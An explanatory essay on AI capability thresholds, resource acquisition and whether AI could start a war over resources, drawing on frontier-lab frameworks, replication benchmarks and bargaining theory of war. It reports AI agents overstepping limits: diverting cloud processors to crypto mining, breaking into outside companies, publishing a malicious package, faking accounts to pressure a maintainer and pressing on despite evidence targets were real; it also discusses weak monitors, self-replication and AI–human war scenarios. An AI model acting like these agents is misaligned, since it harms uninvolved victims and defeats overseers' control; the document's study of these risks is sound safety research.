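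Zach Stein-Perlman replies to Davidmanheim that a developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity on purpose with little loss of useful ability. He would rather cap computing power. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is not enough. Perplexity does capture gains from better algorithms, which a cap on computing power misses.

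Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's overall capability relative to people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI passed humans years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. Perplexity also doesn't show what a model tends to do, what it has access to, or whether its safeguards work. Two models with equal scores could pose very different risks if a developer had trained only one of them to hack.

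Perplexity is therefore better suited to deciding when extra testing must start than to deciding whether a model is safe. Pachocki's proposal is compatible with this, since he would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

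Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki suggests that developers stop at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers could base the milestone on an existing OpenAI test, in which such a monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes. For example, they could agree not to train past a given score until a new monitor catches 90% of such mistakes in a test that outsiders run.

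## Thresholds for AI systems that acquire resources on their own

Developers want monitors that still work on very capable models, partly because these models might take money, computing power or access that nobody gave them. Researchers call this resource acquisition, and it worries them even when the model's goal is harmless, because resources help with almost any goal.

### Why almost any goal favours resources

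The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that more space, time, matter and energy would help a system achieve nearly any goal, because computation and physical action use them up. He predicted that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. He called this instrumental convergence.

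To get from there to a prediction about a particular system, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
2. More resources would help it achieve the goal.
3. The system recognises this and can get the resources at a cost below the benefit.
4. Nothing in its training or its other goals holds it back.

The claim that resources help has the best support. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, a system might face a fork where the left path leads to one outcome and the right path leads to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, going right is best 75% of the time. Resources similarly keep more outcomes available.

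In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but no separate bias towards acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the reasoning supports fears of catastrophe only weakly. Having money does leave more choices later in most ordinary situations, so the premise still holds there. But both results are about goals in general, and developers train models for particular goals.

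Whether AI systems have goals in the required sense is more disputed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI far beyond human ability is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way. A sceptic can answer that today's models learned to imitate text and satisfy human raters, and may have no lasting goal to gather resources for. This is a fair objection to predictions that an AI will hoard resources for decades, but it is weaker for a model that works for a day on one task, because a password or some money can be useful within that day.

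The premise about cost depends on the situation. Suppose a system completes its task with probability $p_0$ using what it has, and with probability $p_1$ if it also takes something it shouldn't. With probability $d$, somebody notices the theft and shuts the system down. If the system cares only about the task, theft pays when

$$(1-d)\,p_1 > p_0, \quad \text{or} \quad d < 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

A system that would succeed 90% of the time without stealing resources, and 99% of the time with stolen resources, should not steal if the chance of detection is above about 9%. If a system's chances are 10% without theft and 50% with it, stealing improves its chances unless the chance of detection is above 80%. So the argument applies most strongly to systems given very hard or impossible tasks, and monitoring can deter even a system with no scruples.

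Omohundro describes the "drives" as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them, so the last premise can fail. Developers train models to respect permissions, and how well that training works is an empirical question. Arguments about usefulness can't settle it, because a stolen wallet would be useful to almost every passenger on a train, yet very few passengers steal one.

### How companies word the threshold

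OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written a version that somebody could in principle test. All three ask what a system could do rather than what it will do:

| Threshold | Ability | Access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that add up to severe harm | not mentioned | make it a Tracked Category |
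| Google DeepMind, Stealth and Situational Awareness | understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight | not mentioned | periodic assessments of the remaining risk |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | heavy reliance and extensive access to sensitive assets | account of abilities, propensities, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports |

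OpenAI's definition is the only one that names resource acquisition, but it is very narrow. It requires severe harm, measured on the same scale as OpenAI's other categories, so a system that could pay for its own servers through honest freelance work would not qualify. To avoid counting the same danger twice, OpenAI also excludes systems that rely on abilities it tracks elsewhere. This rules out any system that gets its computers by hacking, which now looks like one of the more likely routes. OpenAI treats replication as a Research Category because it considers the threat models too immature. If a system met the description, OpenAI would therefore set up a proper threshold, and only that threshold would trigger safeguards.

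In OpenAI's framework for legal compliance, the top tier for loss of control also gives the example of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory and reserves this one for models that outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects. A model could become good at acquiring resources long before it met that standard.

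Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework included levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out what would serve its goals, including deceiving its overseers. It described these levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attached no rule about acceptable risk. The current version replaces them with one Tracked Capability Level, which a model reaches when its instrumental reasoning gives it so much stealth and awareness that, without further precautions, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording puts the burden of proof on the company, because a model can reach the level just because the evidence is too poor to rule out that risk. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness for this purpose, and reported in *Evaluating Frontier Models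 for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) that no model they tested showed worrying levels of either.

Google DeepMind considers a model's propensities only after the model has reached the level. It can then accept the model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold covers systems that already have access granted by people and could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A system doesn't have to acquire anything to meet it. The threshold concerns what a system could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so the model's actual inclinations don't affect whether it qualifies. The nearest example is a model used inside an AI company, where it could tamper with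 the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

Because access is part of the threshold, a company can cross it by giving an old model new permissions, and go back below it by revoking them. This seems to describe the danger correctly, since people voluntarily give AI systems a great deal of access.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that new tools increasingly let the systems carry out transactions as well as read data.

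### Tests of replication

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran the early tests of whether a model could gain resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment and colleagues reported giving four simple agents twelve tasks related to these abilities. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

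The UK institute's *RepliBench* (Sid Black and colleagues, 2025) divided the problem more finely, into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running that copy on other computers, and keeping it running. With ten attempts per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

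Scores then rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. UK AISI found that the strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages. It judged that these models, now more than a year old, were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

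Some later work looks at how companies use their models instead of testing the models on isolated tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Why passing the parts does not show the whole

To replicate in the real world, a system has to complete all the stages in order without being stopped. If it has an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it completes all four only $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of the time. But if it can try each stage three times without being noticed, its chance at each rises to about 94%, and its overall chance to about 77%. Its overall chance therefore depends heavily on whether failed attempts are noticed, which a test of one stage in isolation doesn't measure.

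The tasks are also simpler than their real counterparts, and testers may provide what would be hardest for the model to obtain. Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two openly available models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Anyone can download those models' weights, but a model whose developer guards its weights would have to steal them before it could copy itself.

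A model that fails one stage of a task may still be able to complete the whole. If it can't pass an identity check, for example, it might find a person to pass it or use an existing account. Testers who score each stage separately can miss a route that skips one.

### What systems took in 2025 and 2026

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team that trained an AI agent using Alibaba's cloud service, describes a case close to Omohundro's prediction. During reinforcement learning, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The team noticed after the service's firewall reported security violations.

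As Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, OpenAI models carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face autonomously, and some experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and other use of models with tools. Meta and Google disclosed break-ins too, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

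Anthropic has published the most detailed analysis of its own cases. In four incidents, Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

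Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to open an account and looked for money to pay for one, then found another way to register and published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it because the company had the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

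In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later revised its July assessment, concluding that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

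In the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, the testers gave the model internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays, telling the model that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

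| Case | Ability | Propensity | Faulty set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on Alibaba's cloud | yes | yes, since nobody requested the behaviour | partly: it could reach outside computers |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | yes | likely, but its strength depends on their instructions | partly: monitoring had gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's exercise | yes | strong evidence | yes |
| Anthropic's research model | yes | some: it stopped, but in most replays it carried on | yes |
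| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | some: it attacked much less when given signs that it lacked permission | yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | unclear: Anthropic has studied this case least | yes |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK institute's test | yes | strong evidence | no: access was deliberate |

A faulty set-up gives a model an opportunity, but what the model does with it is still evidence about its propensity. The instructions matter more, because Anthropic had told its models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a model would act when asked to summarise a report.

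The behaviour also looks more common in some situations than in others. Anthropic first found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when it built an exercise that Mythos 5 could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. This fits the calculation about theft, in which a system with little chance of succeeding honestly has the most to gain from stealing.

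Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their exercises, worked with other agents, or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents therefore support the modest form of the argument, that a system will sometimes take what it needs for its current task. They are not evidence that any system gathers resources for its own long-term goals.

### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

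Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The argument combined claims about ability (the models probably lack strong covert skills), propensity (severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely) and safeguards (Anthropic would probably contain much of the remaining danger). The report also conceded that models might have stronger covert skills, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believed.

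Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

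METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). A reviewer can then conclude that the risk is at most 1%, even without trusting the evidence about the model's propensities or safeguards. If the chance is 30% for a later model, the reviewer can conclude only that the risk is at most 30%, even if alignment and safeguards are no worse. Anthropic's policy allows arguments that rest mainly on limited capability, but Anthropic expects them to need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR later found that Anthropic's models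 were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this other support could be needed soon.

The other support would have to include evidence about propensity, which is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on the existing tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. In a simulated version of that incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

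## What it would mean for AI to start a war over resources

The models in those incidents took passwords, accounts and processors, but this did not lead to war. The fear that AI could start wars over resources is about much more than theft, and each of its main words has several meanings. Researchers who compile lists of wars have already had to choose among some of those meanings.

### How researchers count wars

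The Correlates of War project lists wars since 1816. According to Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, the project counts a conflict as a war if organised armed forces engage in sustained combat that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The total includes soldiers who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses a much lower threshold. According to the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026), it records an armed conflict when a government fights another government or an organised opposition group and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle in a year.

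Both projects measure war in human deaths. If two states sent drones to destroy each other's factories for a year and killed fewer than 25 people, neither project would record anything. Some definitions don't require a minimum number of deaths. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson, quoted in the course notes *War and the Long Peace*, define war as "sustained, coordinated violence between political organizations". That could include the drone attacks, but it leaves open whether a group of AI systems could be a political organisation.

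Neither project has a category for wars over resources. The Correlates of War rule doesn't depend on what a war is about. UCDP records the issue, but only as territory, government, or both. This classification is based on the parties' stated positions, and Pettersson warns that the stated issue "says nothing about why the parties are fighting". Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 therefore can't be recorded as a war over oil, although *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) attributes it to a dispute over an oil field. Anyone who wants to count resource wars has to judge motives, and motives can rest on mistakes. In the 1930s Paraguay fought Bolivia for the Gran Chaco, a region that people wrongly thought held a lot of oil.

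"Start" can mean striking first or causing the war. David Singer and Melvin Small, who founded the Correlates of War project, defined the initiator as the side whose forces made the first attack in strength, and stressed that this didn't identify who had caused the war. Sarkees notes that they wavered when one side occupied undefended land and the other fired first. The same difficulty would arise if an AI system quietly took control of a power grid and soldiers then stormed the control room.

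"AI" could mean a party with aims of its own, a tool that a commander uses, an adviser that persuades a government to attack, or the prize that states fight over. These four roles combine with two cut-offs for deaths, two senses of "start" and two ways to decide what a war is about (the stated issue or the underlying motive) to give the phrase at least 32 readings, some of which don't depend on what an AI system can do.

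### Four invented cases

Suppose an investment firm's trading agent runs short of processors, breaks into a cloud company's data centre and locks the staff out for two days. The agent has seized a resource without being told to, but neither project would record a war or even a small conflict, because nobody fought. If the outage also killed 40 hospital patients, those still wouldn't be deaths in battle between two organised parties.

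In another case, an army's targeting system mistakes a supply convoy across the border for an attack. An officer trusts the system and orders a strike, and ten days of fighting kill 1,400 soldiers. The Correlates of War project would count this as a war and name the officer's state as the initiator. UCDP would count it only if the two states had stated incompatible positions about territory or government. An existing border dispute would meet this criterion. Without a stated dispute over territory or government, the conflict might not count, despite the 1,400 deaths. If it clearly failed the criterion, it also wouldn't go on UCDP's list of "unclear cases", which UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as cases that probably qualify but lack information on one criterion.

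A state might also invade its neighbour's industrial region to capture the plants that make advanced AI chips, in a war that kills 5,000 soldiers. Both projects would count this as a war, and UCDP would code it as a war over territory if the invader claimed the region. AI gave the invader a motive, but no AI system started the war.

Finally, a mining company lets an AI system make all its management decisions. The system hires armed guards to hold a lithium deposit that a militia also claims, and 60 guards and militia members die within a year. That is far below the Correlates of War cut-off, but UCDP also records "non-state conflicts", in which battles between two organised armed groups, neither of them a government, kill at least 25 people in a year. The guards would probably count as an organised armed group.

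If the guards fought the national army instead, the conflict would have to meet UCDP's main definition, which requires an opposition organisation that uses force to influence who governs or who controls a territory. A company that only wanted lithium might not qualify. An AI system with no human followers could not qualify, because Pettersson defines an opposition organisation as a "group of people" with a name.

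| Case | Role of AI | Correlates of War | UCDP | Over resources? | Did AI start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent seizes processors | independent party | no | no | yes | yes, but it isn't a war |
| Targeting system's false alarm | tool | yes | only with a stated dispute over territory or government | not unless the dispute concerns them | as a cause, not as the initiator |
| States fight over chip factories | prize | yes | yes, probably as territory | yes, in motive | no |
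| AI-run firm hires guards | party that acts through people | no, below 1,000 deaths | probably, as a non-state conflict | yes | as a cause; the initiator is whichever group attacked first |

The trading agent acts most independently, but its case is the furthest from war. The fight over factories is the clearest resource war, but it could happen without any AI system doing anything. The mining company's case is closest to what people seem to fear, though the company needs people who agree to carry guns for it.

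### Why parties fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they don't avoid this loss by agreeing in advance on roughly the division they expect the war to produce.

Suppose sides A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight for it, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. War is worth $0.6 \times 100 - 10 = 50$ to A and $0.4 \times 100 - 10 = 30$ to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, so both prefer a split that gives A between 50 and 70.

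These shares make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If the whole prize is worth 1, A wins with probability $p$ and the costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$, the range for A's share $x$ is

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the total cost of the war. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal.

The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since states can usually add money or concessions on another issue to a deal. He thinks two other obstacles matter more.

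The first is private information. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.85, it expects 75 from war and demands at least that much. B, which still puts A's chance at 0.6, will concede at most 70, so no deal exists. In general, optimism rules out a deal when

$$p_A - p_B > c_A + c_B,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two sides' estimates of A's chance. Here the estimates differ by 25 points and the costs add up to only 20.

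Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, but each also gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its plans would have made it harder for Japan to win.

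Fearon's other obstacle is that neither side can bind itself to keep a deal. Suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today and will rise to 0.9. A will then be able to get 80 by fighting, which leaves at most 20 for B, whereas B can expect 30 if it fights now. A might promise not to use its new strength, but nobody can enforce that promise. B attacks because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger.

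If the prize yields its value over time, A can sometimes avoid war by giving B a larger share early on. In Fearon's fuller model, A later offers B the least it will accept, which in this example is nothing once A is strong. B will therefore choose peace only if it gets at least 30% of the prize's value before the balance shifts. If less than that arrives before the shift, B will prefer to fight even if A gives it everything that does. A fast shift is therefore more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

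A first-strike advantage can have a similar effect. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% of the time if B does. A now needs at least 65 to accept peace, and B will let it have at most 55. Deals that both would prefer to war still exist, but under any of them at least one side would do better by launching a surprise attack. Fearon thinks this rarely causes a war by itself, though it can make other causes worse by narrowing the range of deals that would hold.

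Some prizes also make their owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Chip factories could be such a prize, because an army may fight better with the chips. A state that gave up half its factories to avoid war might then be too weak to defend the rest.

### War between AI systems and people

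The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems as a party in their own right. He uses "war" broadly to mean any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict fought to achieve a goal. He argues that peace would be harder to keep between people and AI systems than between states if the systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

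Conflicting goals are the easiest of these to grant. Goldstein relies partly on the argument that resources help with almost any goal, but even without it, rivals for the same electricity or land have conflicting goals. He points out that most such rivals never fight. For strategic reasoning, he cites tests in which models predicted what people believed, and evidence that models can plan. Current models plan much better than those he cites.

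The condition about power excludes systems much weaker than people, which would pose little threat, and systems vastly stronger, which would have no reason to bargain. Goldstein compares the stronger systems to humans who step on anthills. His argument covers the wide range between these extremes.

Thousands of separate AI systems may not be a party that can fight a war, but Goldstein argues that they could form one in stages, perhaps beginning with labor strikes against the companies that use them and moving on to shared funds, mutual protection and taxes. He adds that a government isn't necessary, because one powerful agent, many copies of one model or a loose guerrilla movement could also fight. The stages are conceivable, but people would easily notice a strike by AI workers and have time to respond. Many copies of one model seem a more realistic threat, since they might coordinate without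 building any institutions, though Anthropic's incidents showed no sign of this.

#### Would the two sides disagree about who would win?

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreement. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and AI systems behave unpredictably in new settings. It is also unclear how well existing weapons would work, since a biological weapon can't infect a data centre.

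These reasons show that the outcome would be hard to predict, but not that the two sides would predict different outcomes. If both thought either side's chance of winning was between 20% and 80%, they might settle on a cautious deal. Goldstein considers this objection and replies that AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently, that people may dismiss AI systems as mere tools and assume victory, and that bluffing works better when nobody knows the truth.

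The first of these replies is inconsistent with Fearon's strict version of the theory, because fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. But real governments don't meet that standard. Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent refused to back down. I suspect this supports more of Goldstein's argument than his own appeal to rational parties does.

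The size of the disagreement relative to the losses from war also matters. In the example, estimates 25 points apart prevent a deal because the two sides would lose only 20 in total by fighting. If each side stood to lose 40, because the fighting would wreck cities and data centres, A would settle for 45 even if it still believed its chance of winning was 0.85. Goldstein doesn't estimate how far apart the two sides would be or how much they would lose, so he identifies a danger but doesn't show that it is large.

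#### Would power shift too fast for a deal?

This is the strongest part of Goldstein's case. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can speed up its own development. People might therefore expect a deal they strike today to look much worse in two years. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, citing a later argument by Fearon that rational parties can often adjust their deals to a gradual change in power.

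Some likely disputes would also be about power. If people and AI systems bargained over whether the systems may improve themselves, or whether people may switch them off, any concession would change who could win a later fight. Ceding the islands that the Soviet Union demanded from Finland in 1939 would have had the same effect.

But unlike rising powers in history, AI systems now depend on their rivals for factories and electricity. People can slow the shift by training less capable models, so Goldstein recommends a cap on AI progress. Developers compete with one another, though, and a cap works only if nearly all of them accept it.

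In a preventive war, the side that expects to lose power attacks first, and here that side would be humans. Under the Correlates of War rule, humans would count as the initiators even though growing AI ability had caused the war, and even if the AI systems had done nothing violent beforehand.

#### Could the two sides keep a war limited?

Goldstein also argues that a war would escalate easily. He gives each side a choice between limited and total war, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

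| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But if the other side holds back with probability $q$, holding back is the better choice only when $0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1-q)$, that is, when $q > 0.5$. So each side has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

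States build that confidence around obvious limits, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or a ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein doubts that these limits would work with AI systems, which may have no civilians to protect and whose data centres may stand inside human cities. Fearon's discussion of a similar game suggests an objection. In that game, each side would attack only if it expected the other to, and Fearon thinks that a few parties could easily solve it by talking. People and AI systems can talk too, so they could negotiate a limit instead of waiting for one to become obvious, though both would still need to be able to recognise when it had been violated.

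Several of Goldstein's remedies conflict with each other. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and rights to own property and make contracts. Trade would give both sides more to lose from war. If fighting also ended trade worth 15 to each side, the costs in the example would rise to 25 each, and A would accept 60 even if it believed its chance of winning was 0.85. But property and territory would also make AI systems more powerful, and Goldstein most wants to prevent their power from growing faster.

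### Whether smarter systems would avoid costly conflict

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) dispute the hope that very capable AI systems would be too clever to fight wasteful wars. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for all the agents involved. They claim that artificial general intelligences might fail to avoid conflicts that are costly to themselves, and that conflicts that are costly to people might not be costly to the AI systems.

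Fearon's theory supports the claim that intelligence is not enough to prevent war. Side B in the earlier example makes no mistake when it attacks a rising rival. B would gain from an enforceable promise by the rival, but intelligence alone doesn't make promises enforceable.

Advanced AI systems might, however, be able to make promises in ways that states cannot. Two systems could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a third system that both trust to enforce a deal. If this worked, it would remove much of the problem. But a system that opens its code to a rival may also reveal how to attack it, much as Japan would have weakened itself by revealing its plans in 1904, so it may have reason to refuse. The inspecting system would also have to know that the code it sees is the code actually running.

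If A is an AI system with secure copies elsewhere, so that it loses nothing by fighting, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 60–70. It doesn't disappear, because B still wants to avoid its own losses. But if training has also given A a liking for punishing rivals, so that it values fighting itself at 15, war is worth 75 to A. B will concede at most 70, so no deal exists. Indifference to loss makes war more likely, but only a liking for conflict strong enough to outweigh the other side's losses removes the range altogether. Such a liking is a propensity, so a capability test wouldn't show whether a model has it.

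The definition also depends on who counts as a party. Two AI systems might avoid a fight by dividing a city's electricity between them. They would have bargained perfectly by their own standards, but the city's residents would have lost a resource without a war, as the cloud company did in the trading agent case.

### When scarcity makes war more likely

Acemoglu and colleagues show that war over a resource can become more or less likely as the resource runs out, depending on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. In their model, one country owns a limited stock of a resource such as oil, and another country buys it but can also arm itself and invade.

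Suppose the available quantity halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises fourfold, so the remaining half is worth twice what the whole was, and the motive for war grows. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises only about 1.4 times, so what remains is worth about 30% less than the whole was, and scarcity weakens the motive for war. The cited estimates for oil are well below 1 in the short run and still below 1 in the long run, so for oil the common assumption looks right.

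Competition between sellers can bring war sooner. Individual oil companies don't consider that pumping more today brings an invasion closer. If they expect an invasion, they pump faster to sell what they can before they lose their oil, and the growing scarcity hastens the war. A government that controls its country's oil sales can slow the pumping and may prevent the war.

But government control can also cause a war that a free market would have avoided. When a government sets the terms, the buying country has to stay armed every year to get a good offer. If staying armed costs the two countries a total of 30 over the years and a war would cost them 20, they can't both do better by keeping the peace. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list such "costs of peace" as a reason for rational parties to fight, alongside private information, broken promises and indivisible prizes.

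The model doesn't include AI. Among the resources AI uses, it fits minerals better than computing power. Minerals come from a limited stock, as oil does, while factories make new chips every year, and building another factory can end a shortage. Demand for chips might still be inelastic in a crisis if armies and companies had no substitute for them.

AI could also change the elasticity. If a system discovered a cheap replacement for a rare metal, buyers would have an alternative, which would reduce the reward for seizing a mine. A system so useful that no government dared to be without it would increase the reward for seizing the materials it runs on.

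### Why no level of ability marks a war

A capability threshold concerns one system, but a war involves at least two parties. Whether they fight depends on what each believes about the other, what they would lose by fighting, how their strength is changing, and whether they can trust each other's promises. Testers who examine a model alone can observe very little of this.

This wouldn't matter so much if greater ability always made war more likely, because a high enough level could then serve as a warning. But the same ability can push in either direction:

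| Ability of AI systems | How it could make war more likely | How it could make war less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outcome of battles | only one side has it and can't prove what it knows | both sides have it, and their estimates converge |
| Finding flaws in computer systems | it rewards whoever strikes first | defenders use it to fix the flaws |
| Speeding up research | one side's power grows too fast for deals to adjust | the weaker side catches up gradually |
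| Checking whether others keep agreements | inspections reveal weak points | promises become credible |
| Finding new materials | a deposit that was worthless becomes a prize | buyers no longer need the scarce material |

Even raw military strength does not consistently make war more or less likely. In the example of the prize of 100, suppose A's chance of winning has risen to 0.95, and both sides know this and expect no further change. A will accept anything above 85, and B, which would expect to lose more than it gained from a war, will accept almost any terms. The two sides can therefore reach a deal, as they could at 0.6. The dangerous period was the rise from 0.6 to 0.95, when B could still gain by attacking. A test that placed the system at either level would not show how quickly its chance of winning was changing.

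The example also shows why the absence of war is a poor measure of safety. At 0.95, B keeps at most 15 of the 100, and there is no war. If B is humanity, most people would call that outcome a catastrophe.

Some abilities may be necessary for war even if none is sufficient. An AI system can't fight as an independent party unless it can obtain money or equipment, keep itself running while people try to stop it, and either control weapons or persuade people to use them. A developer that could show its model lacked any one of these abilities could rule out that kind of war for the time being. Developers already reason this way about biological weapons when they look for the step at which novices fail.

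This reply is sound for AI as an independent party, and it gives a good reason to keep testing whether models can acquire resources and copy themselves. It works less well for the other roles. A targeting system can cause a war by mistake with very little capability, and a less capable one may be more dangerous because it raises more false alarms. An adviser can cause a war if a leader believes it. When AI is the prize, it doesn't have to do anything for people to fight over it, and the Gran Chaco suggests that it may not have to be as valuable as they think.

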